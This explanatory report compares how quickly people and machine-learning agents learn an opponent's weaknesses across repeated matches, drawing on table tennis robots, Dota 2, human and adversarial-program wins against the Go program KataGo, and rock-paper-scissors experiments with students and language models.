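# Why machine learning agents are slower than people to learn an opponent's weaknesses from match to match

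## What it means to exploit an opponent, and how to measure how fast it is done

Opponent exploitation means winning more against a particular opponent than sound general play would, by finding that opponent's habits and taking advantage of them. A poker player does this by no longer bluffing someone who never folds, and a tennis player who has lost two matches to the same serve does it by standing a metre further left to return it in the third. Game theorists have worked on the problem since the early 1950s, and machine learning researchers later took it up, mostly calling it opponent modeling.

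People do much of their learning about an opponent's weaknesses between matches. Most game-playing systems built with machine learning start the tenth match against an opponent with the same strategy they had at the start of the first, whatever happened in the earlier matches. There are exceptions, and in at least one simple game the best language models now find an opponent's patterns sooner than people do.

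### Games, matches and policies

A repeated game is the same game played many times by the same players, who can base their choices on what happened before. A round is a single decision or exchange, such as one throw in rock-paper-scissors or one rally in table tennis. A match is one complete game made of rounds, and a series is several matches against the same opponent.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its move from what it observes. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it plays. A fixed policy's weights do not change during or between matches, and it keeps no memory of earlier matches. It can still react to events within a match. If it observes the last ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can make one move after three rocks in a row and another after three papers. But when the next match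 begins, it no longer has those observations.

Many well-known systems learned their policies through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The person it later plays has no part in that training.

### An opponent who likes rock

In rock-paper-scissors, a win pays +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Every two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors that value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. A player who does this breaks even on average against every opponent, even a weak one.

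Now suppose the opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average of 0.25 points per round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns most against this particular opponent. Over 100 rounds it earns about 25 points on average, while equilibrium play earns none. Exploitation in the strict sense means using an opponent's habits to earn more than an equilibrium strategy would. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, argue for it with a more extreme example, an opponent who has thrown rock in each of the first thousand rounds. Few people would keep playing the equilibrium strategy against that opponent, since it throws paper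 only a third of the time.

If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses 1 per round, so 25 rounds of scissors wipe out the profit from 100 rounds of the old habit. Exploitability measures this risk. *StratFormer* (2026) defines a strategy's exploitability as the extra payoff, relative to equilibrium, that an opponent can get by countering it optimally. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 per round. The opponent's original habit of favoring rock has an exploitability of 0.25, which is the profit per round from always playing paper against it.

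There are policies in between, and some are much better bargains than others:

| Policy | Earns per round from the rock-lover | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third, never scissors | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle policy keeps two thirds of the profit with a third of the exposure, because rock breaks even on average against this opponent and beats scissors if the opponent switches to it.

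Equally predictable opponents can differ in how much a player can gain by exploiting them. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, compare two players who both throw rock 60% of the time. The first throws paper 30% of the time and scissors 10%, while the second throws paper 10% and scissors 30%. The two are equally predictable in the information-theoretic sense, but always playing paper earns 0.5 per round against the first and only 0.3 against the second, because the second throws scissors more often.

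All of this assumes a two-player zero-sum game. Ganzfried and Sun point out that with more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, an equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee, so the safe baseline that exploitation departs from may not exist.

### Three abilities that look alike

Beating the same person ten times in a row shows that a machine plays well, but not that it has learned anything about that person. Playing well against anyone, adapting within a match, and applying lessons from one match to the next are different abilities, and a system can have any of them without the others.

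A tournament of rock-paper-scissors programs shows the difference between the first two. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs from competitions held in the early 2000s and played them against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. Random play averaged 0 points per match, as expected in theory. The best program, Greenberg, averaged 288, and no program in the pool beat it by more than about 4 points per match. Greenberg continually predicts the opponent's next throw in many ways and acts on whichever have been working.

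Greenberg adapts superbly within a single match but carries nothing it learns into the next. The competition gave each program the moves of the current match and nothing that would identify the opponent, so Greenberg would begin a second match against the same program with no information from the first.

In more complex games, the abilities are harder to separate. A chess player who does better in the second match may have learned about the opponent or may have learned more chess. Brockbank and Vul favour rock-paper-scissors because it offers very little general expertise to acquire, so a player who takes the lead over hundreds of rounds has probably learned to predict the opponent.

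### The steps of exploitation

Going from a string of past rounds to a better result in the next match takes five steps.

1. Remember what happened, in this match and in earlier ones, and who the opponent was.
2. Infer a habit from the record. The result is an opponent model, an estimate of how this opponent will act in each situation.
3. Compute a counter-strategy, which may be the full best response or something more cautious.
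4. Limit the risk, in case the model is wrong or the opponent changes.
5. Carry the lesson forward, so that the next match starts from the model and not from zero.

Researchers divide exploitation into slightly different steps. In Ganzfried and Sun's procedure, an agent starts with a prior belief about the opponent's strategy, then repeatedly observes some play, updates the belief, and responds to the average strategy under that belief. They prove that responding to the average loses nothing, because a strategy's expected payoff against a distribution of possible opponents equals its payoff against their average. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, describe a chain from history to forecast, best response, action, and payoff.

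The steps are worth measuring separately because any one of them can fail while the others work, and a final score does not show which one failed. Xie and colleagues tested the language model GPT-5.4 in a repeated hide-and-seek game. When they gave the model correct information about what its opponent believed, its predictions and choices improved. It had more difficulty inferring those beliefs from the game history, and asking it to write down its beliefs or keep notes did not reliably help. Its main weakness was therefore in the second step. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, found a failure at the next step with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. When they told the model its rock-paper-scissors opponent's strategy in plain words, it mostly failed to turn that information into the right throws, and its average lead per six-round match rose only from 0.43 rounds to 0.75.

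Step four is easy to forget because it never matters against a simple computer opponent. Ganzfried and Sun list ways a model of an opponent can be wrong. The opponent may have improved or adapted, or may have been acting, for example by playing very timidly for an hour in order to be aggressive once everyone has adjusted. The sample may also have been so small that the habit was never there. Always playing paper fails the usual standard of safety, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* as exploiting what you can while still guaranteeing yourself at least the value of the game in expectation.

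### Measuring speed

One way to measure how fast an agent learns to exploit an opponent is to track how much more it gains in each match of a series than equilibrium play would. Another, which can lead to a very different conclusion, is to count the rounds it needs before its results come close to those of the best response.

Two players each play ten matches of 100 rounds against the rock-lover. In the first match, both throw at random for 40 rounds, become convinced that the opponent favors rock, and throw paper from then on. Each earns about 15 points out of a possible 25. They are equally fast when counted in rounds, since both took 40 to learn. But one player remembers what it learned, opens every later match with paper, and earns about 25 points in each, while the other starts over every match. After ten matches, the first has about 240 points and the second about 150. The complaint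 that machines are slow to learn an opponent's weaknesses is about this difference, which shows only in the match-by-match scores.

In a test of this kind, Cai and colleagues had a language model play six-round matches, while a second model, trained for the purpose, wrote it notes between matches. They scored each match as rounds won minus rounds lost, averaged the scores over five consecutive matches, and compared the result with that of a player that got no notes. Against an opponent it had not met, the agent with notes averaged 3.28. After five matches against that same opponent, it averaged 5.22 over the next five, close to the maximum of 6. After five warm-up matches against a different opponent, it averaged only 2.56, so the improvement came from knowledge of the particular opponent rather than general practice at the game.

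To measure speed within a match, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, plot the win rate by round against two reference lines, the win rate of random play and that of an oracle that knows the opponent's rule in advance. The plot shows how soon the win rate rises above that of random play and how close it gets to the oracle's.

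Luck affects all of these measurements. Equilibrium play averages 0, but its total over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so winning a single match by 10 is weak evidence of exploitation. Lanctot and colleagues measured an exploitability of 9 points per match for purely random play, whose true exploitability is 0, partly because taking the highest of many noisy averages favors lucky results. Repeating matches and designing tests carefully reduce this problem. In their poker tests, Cai and colleagues dealt the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped, so that neither side could benefit from being dealt a better hand.

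A deeper difficulty is that these measures assume the opponent's strategy stays fixed. In online learning, the study of decisions made round by round, the standard measure is external regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single move every time against the moves the opponent actually made. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known flaw in this measure, which is that an adaptive opponent, one who changes play in response to yours, would not have made the same moves. For example, a player who threw at random for 100 rounds against the rock-lover seems to have missed 25 points by not always playing paper, but an adaptive rock-lover would have responded to constant paper with scissors. The paper instead compares the actual result with the best one available when everybody can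 respond to the history of play. This is the right comparison against a human opponent, but it is much harder to compute.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways a contest between a person and a machine can be unequal, including what each side sees, how much it has practised, what knowledge others have compiled for it, and whether it gets tired or afraid. They conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. This is a good argument against the view they were criticising, that a win at a game proves human-level intelligence. A comparison of learning speed needs only the information, preparation, opponents and number of matches to be equal.

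Information includes the record of past play. Lanctot and colleagues gave their language model the full list of earlier throws before every decision, but people in the usual experiment have to remember them. Giving people a notepad would be just as legitimate, but it would test only inference, not memory.

The 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue is the standard cautionary example about preparation. Canaan and colleagues recount that the IBM team prepared most heavily for the openings it expected against Kasparov, while Kasparov complained that he had not been given Deep Blue's earlier games. None of the lines prepared for Kasparov came up. If they had, Deep Blue would have benefited from its engineers' study of Kasparov, and the credit for exploiting him would have belonged to the engineers. The millions of matches an agent plays against itself are a different kind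 of preparation. They make the agent stronger but contain no information about the person it will face, so they should be counted separately from matches against that person.

The opponents need to have habits that a player can exploit. Brockbank and Vul observe that most rock-paper-scissors experiments paired people either with a computer throwing at random or with a different human each round, and neither offers anything to exploit. Opponents should also be new to both the people and the agents. Lanctot and colleagues trained one agent against the 43 programs, and it earned about 220 points per match from them. When they trained it on 33 and tested it on the other 10, it earned only 120 to 130, so nearly half of its apparent skill at reading opponents came from having trained against them.

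A comparison of people and machine learning agents needs a series of matches to show which learn faster from one match to the next. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing people and language models under equal conditions, giving both the same payoffs, closely matched instructions, the same set of computer opponents and 300 rounds. But each of their games is a single match, so their results show only how players adapt within a match.

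## What happened when people played the same machine repeatedly: table tennis, Dota 2 and Go

There is more evidence about how people learn an opponent's weaknesses than about how agents do. People have played the same machine repeatedly at table tennis, Dota 2 and Go, and some found a weakness and won. It is harder to establish how quickly they found it, because many had studied the machine beforehand or learned about the weakness from someone else.

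### Three games against a table tennis robot

The best-documented case is a robot arm built at Google DeepMind. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested it against 29 people it had never played. A professional coach graded the players as beginner, intermediate or one of two advanced levels, and each then played the robot in three games to 11 points. The three games made up a single match, so the repeated encounters here are the games within each match.

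The robot won 13 of the 29 matches, or 45%. It beat all seven beginners and six of the eleven intermediate players, and it lost to all eleven advanced players. The scores of the individual games show where people improved:

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners (7) | won 0, with 21% of points | won 0, with 28% | won 1, with 33% |
| Intermediate (11) | won 0, with 38% of points | won 8, with 57% | won 7, with 55% |
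| Advanced (11) | won 10, with 66% of points | won 10, with 63% | won 11, with 69% |

The advanced players won from the start, so they did not need to discover anything first. All eleven intermediate players lost the first game, by 4.5 points on average, and then eight of them won the second. If the order of the games made no difference, eight changes in the same direction would happen about once in 128 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. The intermediate players' first games lasted 18 points on average, which is very little play in which to turn a clear defeat into a win.

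Some of the improvement came from players getting used to an unfamiliar paddle fitted with motion-capture lights and to a robot that several found loud and intimidating. They would have played better in the second game even if the robot had no particular weakness. Beginners improved too, although they mostly could not name anything the robot was bad at.

A smaller problem is that the coach, who also refereed, moved four players to a different grade after watching the matches, three of them from beginner to intermediate. That could have put some fast improvers into the intermediate group, but D'Ambrosio and colleagues report the same trends under the original grades.

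The players' written comments after each game are better evidence that they had discovered a weakness. The engineers knew before the study that the robot struggled with heavy underspin, very fast balls, very low balls, and balls landing close to the net. After the first game, most players reported no particular strategy or said they had been testing what the robot could do. After the second and third, skilled players wrote about underspin, and those who mentioned it were significantly more likely to have won their match. They were also better players in general, so the correlation does not prove that underspin won those matches. But they were right that the robot handled underspin badly. It returned about 60% of balls with strong topspin but only half of those with some underspin, and its return rate soon fell to zero as the underspin increased.

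Only a few players mentioned the robot's trouble with speed or with balls near the net. Beginners relied on simple plans such as alternating between its forehand and backhand. Some intermediate players modeled the robot accurately enough to find a weakness but lacked the strokes to exploit it.

### What the robot learned in the same three games

The robot was adapting too. It had 17 separately trained skills, including 13 for rallies, such as a fast backhand or a forehand aimed to the left. Each skill was a small neural network whose weights stayed fixed during play, and a controller selected which one to use.

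Each time the opponent hit the ball in a rally, the controller chose between forehand and backhand. Five hand-written rules then selected one skill each. One rule, for example, selected a skill that would send the ball to the opponent's weaker side, based on a running record of how often this person returned balls from each part of the table. The controller then chose at random from the selected skills, giving more weight to those that usually landed balls like the incoming one and to those with a high "preference", a number it adjusted during the match.

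The preferences followed a standard learning rule called a gradient bandit. After each shot, the preference *H* of every skill *j* changes by

Δ*H*ⱼ = α (*R* − *R̄*)(*z*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)

Here *R* is 1 if the robot's shot landed on the table and 0 if it did not, and *R̄* is the average of *R* so far. *z*ⱼ is 1 for the skill just used and 0 for the others, *p*ⱼ is the probability of choosing skill *j* under the current preferences, and α is the step size. Suppose the robot has been landing half its shots and prefers all 13 rally skills equally. One successful shot then raises the preference for the skill it used by 0.46α and lowers each of the others by 0.04α.

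The robot kept these preferences, and its record of the opponent's returns, from one game to the next. It went back to the same starting preferences for each new person. Most game-playing systems don't carry anything forward about a particular opponent.

The robot had very little data to learn from, however. The study counted about 1,190 rally shots over the 29 matches, which is 41 per match, or about three per match for each rally skill. The robot's preferences for forehand skills still changed, often by 50% or more, but its preferences for most backhand skills hardly changed, and the backhand was its weaker side. Some skills ended up with twice as much weight against one grade of player as against another. The most heavily used skill, a fast backhand, had between 27% and 30% of the weight against every grade.

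In the third game against intermediate players, the robot recovered slightly, from three wins out of eleven to four and from 43% of the points to 45%. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute the recovery to this adaptation, but the change is too small to show that the adaptation worked.

A faster learning rule might not have helped much either, because none of the robot's skills handled heavy underspin well. Balls with underspin stay low after the bounce, and a hard-coded safety limit kept the paddle from getting too close to the table. The robot also had trouble reading extreme spin. It could change how often it used each skill but could not learn a new one during the match. A person who noticed the problem could respond with a stroke learned years earlier.

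The rules probably hid part of the weakness. The robot could not serve, so the human served every time, and neither side could win a point on the serve itself. In a smaller trial with five people, whose own serves counted for half of the points, the robot won one of five matches. Serves accounted for between 23% and 43% of the points it lost in those matches.

### Sony's Ace and the work between events

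Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony, improved more from one event to the next than the people it played. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) recounts its progress. In April 2025 Ace beat elite players but not professionals, as its makers reported in *Nature* a year later. It won its first game against a professional in December 2025. Between February and April 2026 it played eight professionals under official competition rules and won at least one match against seven of them, including Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Four of the eight played only in internal assessments without outside umpires.

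Sony AI describes its own changes at length but says little about its opponents' tactics, so what the professionals attacked is partly guesswork. Hirano thought that a male player with a better serve or more power could break through Ace's defence. The results fit this fairly well, since three of the four men won at least half of their matches and none of the four women did. Measurements of the ball suggest that spin also mattered, because Ace now hits about as fast as the professionals but cannot match their heaviest spin. None of the eight had faced Ace before, so the winners probably beat it with strokes they already had rather than with a plan made for it.

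Shiomi was the only player who faced Ace on two dates. Ace won 75% of their matches on 26 February and all of them on 18 March. This is the opposite of what happened in the second game against DeepMind's robot, but the result comes from one player, and the engineers may have changed Ace in the three weeks between.

Hirano also said that weaknesses are easy to spot in human opponents, because people have emotions, but can be hard to find in a robot. She can guess where a human opponent expects the next serve, and she attacks harder when an opponent seems discouraged. Ace gave her no such cues, and after a mistake "it just resets." If other players rely on these cues too, people may learn about one another faster than matches against robots suggest.

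Between the 2025 matches and those of 2026, Sony's engineers changed nearly every part of Ace:

- They added shots from the 2025 matches, and from internal matches against professionals, to the training data.
- They enlarged the neural network that controls rallies and rewarded it in training for moving early to where it would hit the ball.
- They searched for better serves with a more efficient method, and mirrored every serve so that Ace could use it from either side of the table.
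- They took more than 4 kg off the robot, fitted stronger motors to two joints, and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

They also replaced a collection of networks with a single one that can combine three directions with three kinds of spin. Ace samples from these nine combinations during play, partly to be less predictable, which makes it harder for an opponent to find a habit.

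These changes made Ace stronger against professionals in general, but none of them adapts it to a particular person. The matches it lost in April 2025 affected how it played later only because a team of engineers collected the data and retrained it, and it took them about eight months to get the first win over a professional.

### Ten wins in a row at Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI built a system called OpenAI Five that controlled all five heroes on a team. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the system in an online event, the OpenAI Five Arena. The system won 7,215 games and lost 42.

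Ten of those losses came in a row against the same team, which won by split-pushing. This means attacking in several lanes at once so that the defenders cannot meet every attack as a group.

OpenAI Five lost 0.6% of its games overall, so the chance of it losing ten in a row by luck was practically zero. The winning team had found a reliable method, which kept working because OpenAI Five's policy stayed the same from game to game. An ordinary human team that lost three times to the same plan would try something different in the fourth game.

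The result is much weaker as a measure of how fast people learn, because this team is famous for having won. Humans won only 32 of the event's other 7,247 games, and most players never found anything that worked. To estimate a learning speed, one would need to know how many games the successful team lost before its streak, and how many games other teams played without ever having such a streak. One would also need to know whether the players invented the tactic themselves or picked it up from others during the event.

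### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. KataGo is an open-source Go program, first published in 2019, that learned by self-play and is now far stronger than any human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played it three times in five days. He lost the first game and won the next two.

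In an ordinary game of Go, Black moves first and White receives about 7.5 points in compensation. Shin had a two-stone handicap, so he placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Frank Lantz interviewed about the match on his blog Donkeyspace, estimates that this advantage was worth about 18 points. Even with the same handicap, Morse says, professionals lose about 90% of their casual online games against the Chinese program FineArt.

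Shin also had far more time. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds for each move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Morse adds that the organisers toned down some of the features that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. FineArt's usual opponents get about a minute per move, so its 90% is not a fair estimate of what KataGo should have scored against Shin.

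Shin lost the first game badly, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*). KataGo had opened with a very unusual move. By Morse's account, Shin took this as a sign that the program was choosing moves to exploit him rather than the best moves. He defended too much at first, then overcorrected and started a fight in the centre that he could not win. Morse had drawn the same conclusion about the opening move, but it was wrong, because the handicap mode that produces such moves was off. Shin had formed a model of his opponent from a single move, and it probably lost him the game.

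Two days later he won by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes this as the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. Shin opened with the flying knife, a long and notoriously complicated sequence that fills much of one corner, which left KataGo less of the board on which to catch up. Morse says that Shin had memorised the correct moves for the complicated fight that followed from KataGo itself, and that the program cannot take into account that a human opponent might have done so. The middle of the game was much less comfortable for Shin, who said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing.

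KataGo opened the third game differently. Nothing in the program carries over from one game to the next, so the change most likely came from the small amount of randomness in its search. Shin again avoided large fights and won by 11.5 points, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. He had started about 18.5 points ahead, so he gave up only about seven points over the whole game. Morse thinks Shin accepted some small losses deliberately to keep the position simple.

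Shin's two wins after losing the first game do not clearly show that he learned the machine's weakness, because most of what he changed was not specific to KataGo. He simplified the position and stayed out of fights, as anyone with a large lead over a stronger opponent should. His memorised opening did depend on KataGo, but it came from preparation. Shin "studies extensively with artificial intelligence," according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, and KataGo is free to download. He could practise against the machine, which had no information about him, whereas in Deep Blue's match with Kasparov the imbalance in preparation favoured the machine.

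Three games are also too few to tell learning from luck. If a player won two of the three without learning, the loss would still come first a third of the time.

### A weakness that a machine found and people learned to use

Shin was the first human to defeat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it, but other people had been beating it in unofficial games for more than three years, some of them while giving it a handicap. They used a trick that no human had discovered.

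Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the trick by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, not against itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. Whenever it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, which gave it an almost perfect model of its opponent. No human player has such a model.

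The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

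They trained again, this time against KataGo with the new rule, and found the attack that became famous. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's network evaluates such rings so poorly that it typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about six years of work for a single processor and 14% of KataGo's own training budget. Its results depended on how far KataGo looked ahead, which the researchers measured in visits, the number of positions its search examines before each move:

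| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits, already well above the best humans | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits, over an hour per move on a good home computer | 72% | 50 |

The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily, so its record against KataGo is a clear case of exploitation. It wins because of what it has learned about KataGo, and that knowledge is nearly useless against anyone else.

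Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, then learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games, and used it without help from a computer. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

People also applied the attack more widely than the adversary could. When Wang and colleagues tried the adversary without further training against two other superhuman programs, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, but these opponents moved differently. Human players have used the attack successfully against both programs and at least two more. They understood it as a plan to build a ring and then capture it, which did not depend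 on predicting each reply.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did. In this case a machine was the first to discover an opponent's weakness, using a very large amount of computing, and people were quick to copy the attack.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a version released in May 2023, even though that version used only 32 visits per move. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved program for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% at 100,000, using a slightly different form of the same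 trick. KataGo had learned to resist one version of the attack without fully correcting its misjudgement of rings, although beating it now took more computation.

According to Morse, the obvious forms of the attack no longer worked by the summer of 2026, because the developers had kept training KataGo on positions it had evaluated incorrectly. Morse expects that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand. None of this played a part in Shin's wins. When the developers fix a weakness, everyone who downloads the new version gets the correction, whereas each human player has to learn an attack individually.

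### How fast were the people?

How quickly people learned to beat these machines depends on when one starts counting. Shin started winning after one defeat if the count begins with the first official game, but he may have needed years if it begins with his first practice game against a strong Go program. Pelrine learned to beat KataGo from a collection of game records, but producing those records took a research team and thousands of GPU-days. Both players had an advantage that a newly trained agent lacks when it meets an unknown opponent. Such an agent might also learn much faster if it were given the same amount of earlier play against its opponent, or a written description of the weakness.

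Famous wins also make people look like faster learners than they are. Some Dota 2 teams found split-pushing, but many more found nothing, and many Go players had played KataGo for years without noticing its weakness to the ring attack. In a group of thousands, only one person needs to find a weakness, and the rest can then copy it. This is a real strength of human groups, but it is little evidence of how quickly any one person learns.

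The DeepMind study is the best evidence of how quickly individuals learn, because none of its 29 players had met the robot before and the results include all of them. It suggests that a regular amateur can start beating an unfamiliar machine after about 18 points. It does not show how much of the improvement came from finding the robot's weaknesses and how much from getting used to the paddle and the noise. To separate the two, half of the players could face a different robot in the second game, one that handles underspin well but has some other flaw. If they improved as much as the others, the first game would have mostly taught them how to play against robots. Cai and colleagues ran this kind of check when they warmed up their language model against the wrong opponent, but no one seems to have tried it with people and a robot.

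## Rock-paper-scissors: people and language models against the same opponents

The table tennis study could not separate learning about an opponent from getting used to a strange paddle. Rock-paper-scissors has no equipment to get used to and takes very little skill. Researchers have now had people and language models each play 300 rounds of it against the same programmed opponents. The best models tested found the opponents' habits sooner than the average person did, but slightly older models did far worse than people.

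### Which habits people find

*Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024) provides the human results. In the study, 411 university students each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, or bots. They got 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The students knew that they would face the same opponent throughout, but nothing else about it.

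Seven of the bots each followed a fixed rule 90% of the time and made each of the other two throws 5% of the time, so anyone who knew the rule could win 90% of the rounds. The simplest rules depended on a single earlier throw. One bot usually "shifted up", throwing whatever would have beaten its own last throw, so it cycled from rock to paper to scissors. Another copied the student's last throw. Two harder bots reacted to the result of the last round. One usually repeated a winning throw, shifted up after a loss, and shifted down (to the throw that would have lost to its last one) after a tie. The hardest bot's rule combined the last result with the direction of its own last shift, giving nine situations to tell apart.

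| What the bot's next throw depended on | Bots | Students' average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier throw, its own or the student's | 4 | about 58% to 67% |
| The result of the last round | 2 | 41% and 40% |
| The last result and the bot's last shift | 1 | 34% |

Against the four simple bots, the students' win rate rose quickly and stayed high for most of the game. Against the two that reacted to results, it rose only in the last 100 rounds and stayed far below their win rate against the simple bots. Against the hardest bot, even after 300 rounds, they did no better than random play, which wins 33% of rounds.

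The students' partial success against the two middle bots may not reflect much understanding. Late in the game, students beat these bots reliably only in rounds that followed a tie, and Brockbank and Vul point out that simple habits in the students' own play could produce this pattern. Suppose a student keeps throwing rock until it loses. After a tie on rock, the bot described above shifts down to scissors and loses, then shifts up to rock and ties again. A student who repeats each throw until it loses and then switches would win nearly half of the rounds against this bot, compared with the 41% the students managed. Most of those wins would come just after ties, and the student would need no idea of the bot's rule.

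Win rates also varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Against the simple bots, individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 17 or 18 percentage points, while luck alone would produce about 3. An average of 62% could mean that a little over half of the students worked out the rule and won 85% of their rounds, while the others won a third of theirs. Some people probably learned fast and others not at all, so it is slightly misleading to talk about "how fast people learn".

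### When the opponent is learning too

The other eight bots, which had no fixed habit of their own, looked for habits in the student's play, predicted the student's next throw and countered it. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, ranked these bots by how many counts each one kept. The simplest kept three, such as how often the student shifted up, shifted down or repeated a throw. The most complex kept 27, such as how often each throw followed each possible pair of earlier throws.

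Students won more rounds than they lost against both three-count bots. They beat one of the three bots that kept nine counts and broke even with the other two, but they lost to all three 27-count bots. Against the two most successful bots, only 8 of 46 students finished level or ahead.

To beat an adaptive bot consistently, a player has to exploit the way it adapts. One bot counted how the student's throws related to the bot's previous throw. Brockbank and Vul simulated 1,000 players against it, all of which shifted in the same direction every round. About 36% of them gained a steady advantage of 0.2 wins per round, most of the others broke even, and roughly 10% lost every round. A steady shift is therefore a good plan only for a player who drops it when it fails. The students shifted more regularly against this bot than against a similar one against which regular shifting would have lost,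 and 22 of 26 came out ahead, so they seem to have been fairly selective about using this strategy.

The students were much less able to drop complicated habits. Those who could not find a complicated pattern in an opponent's play also could not remove one from their own. The patterns that the bots exploited most successfully were the ones that people had shown most strongly when playing one another in an earlier experiment, with a correlation of 0.96 across the eight bots.

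*Behavior in Strategic Settings* (Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same abilities on a much larger scale, in a million games. Wang and colleagues cite it as further evidence that people adapt to regularities in an opponent's play, but only to a limited extent.

### Four language models take the same test

In late 2025, Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who led the attack on KataGo) ran four language models against all 15 bots: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, which anyone can download. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot, for a total of 90,000 throws per model. Before every throw, the model received the rules and a list of all earlier rounds.

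Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and reached a near-optimal win rate sooner. By the end of the game, people were winning at a similar rate, which suggests that the models' main advantage was learning faster.

That description fits the simple bots better than the others. The stronger models outperformed people most against the two bots that reacted to results, where people were still not far above chance after 200 rounds. So these models found easy habits earlier and also found some harder habits that most people missed.

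GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on. Each round adds evidence about the opponent, so a player that used the evidence properly should have improved or at least held steady. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model could not make sense of such a long history. It also performed close to chance against the two bots that reacted to results.

The adaptive bots were harder for everyone. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 again did better than people against all of them, and learned faster. Against the two hardest bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their rounds, which is worse than throwing at random. The three stronger models avoided being exploited but won only slightly more than a third. They could have won many more, because these bots always counter the throw they predict, so a player who kept the same counts as the bot could usually work out its next throw.

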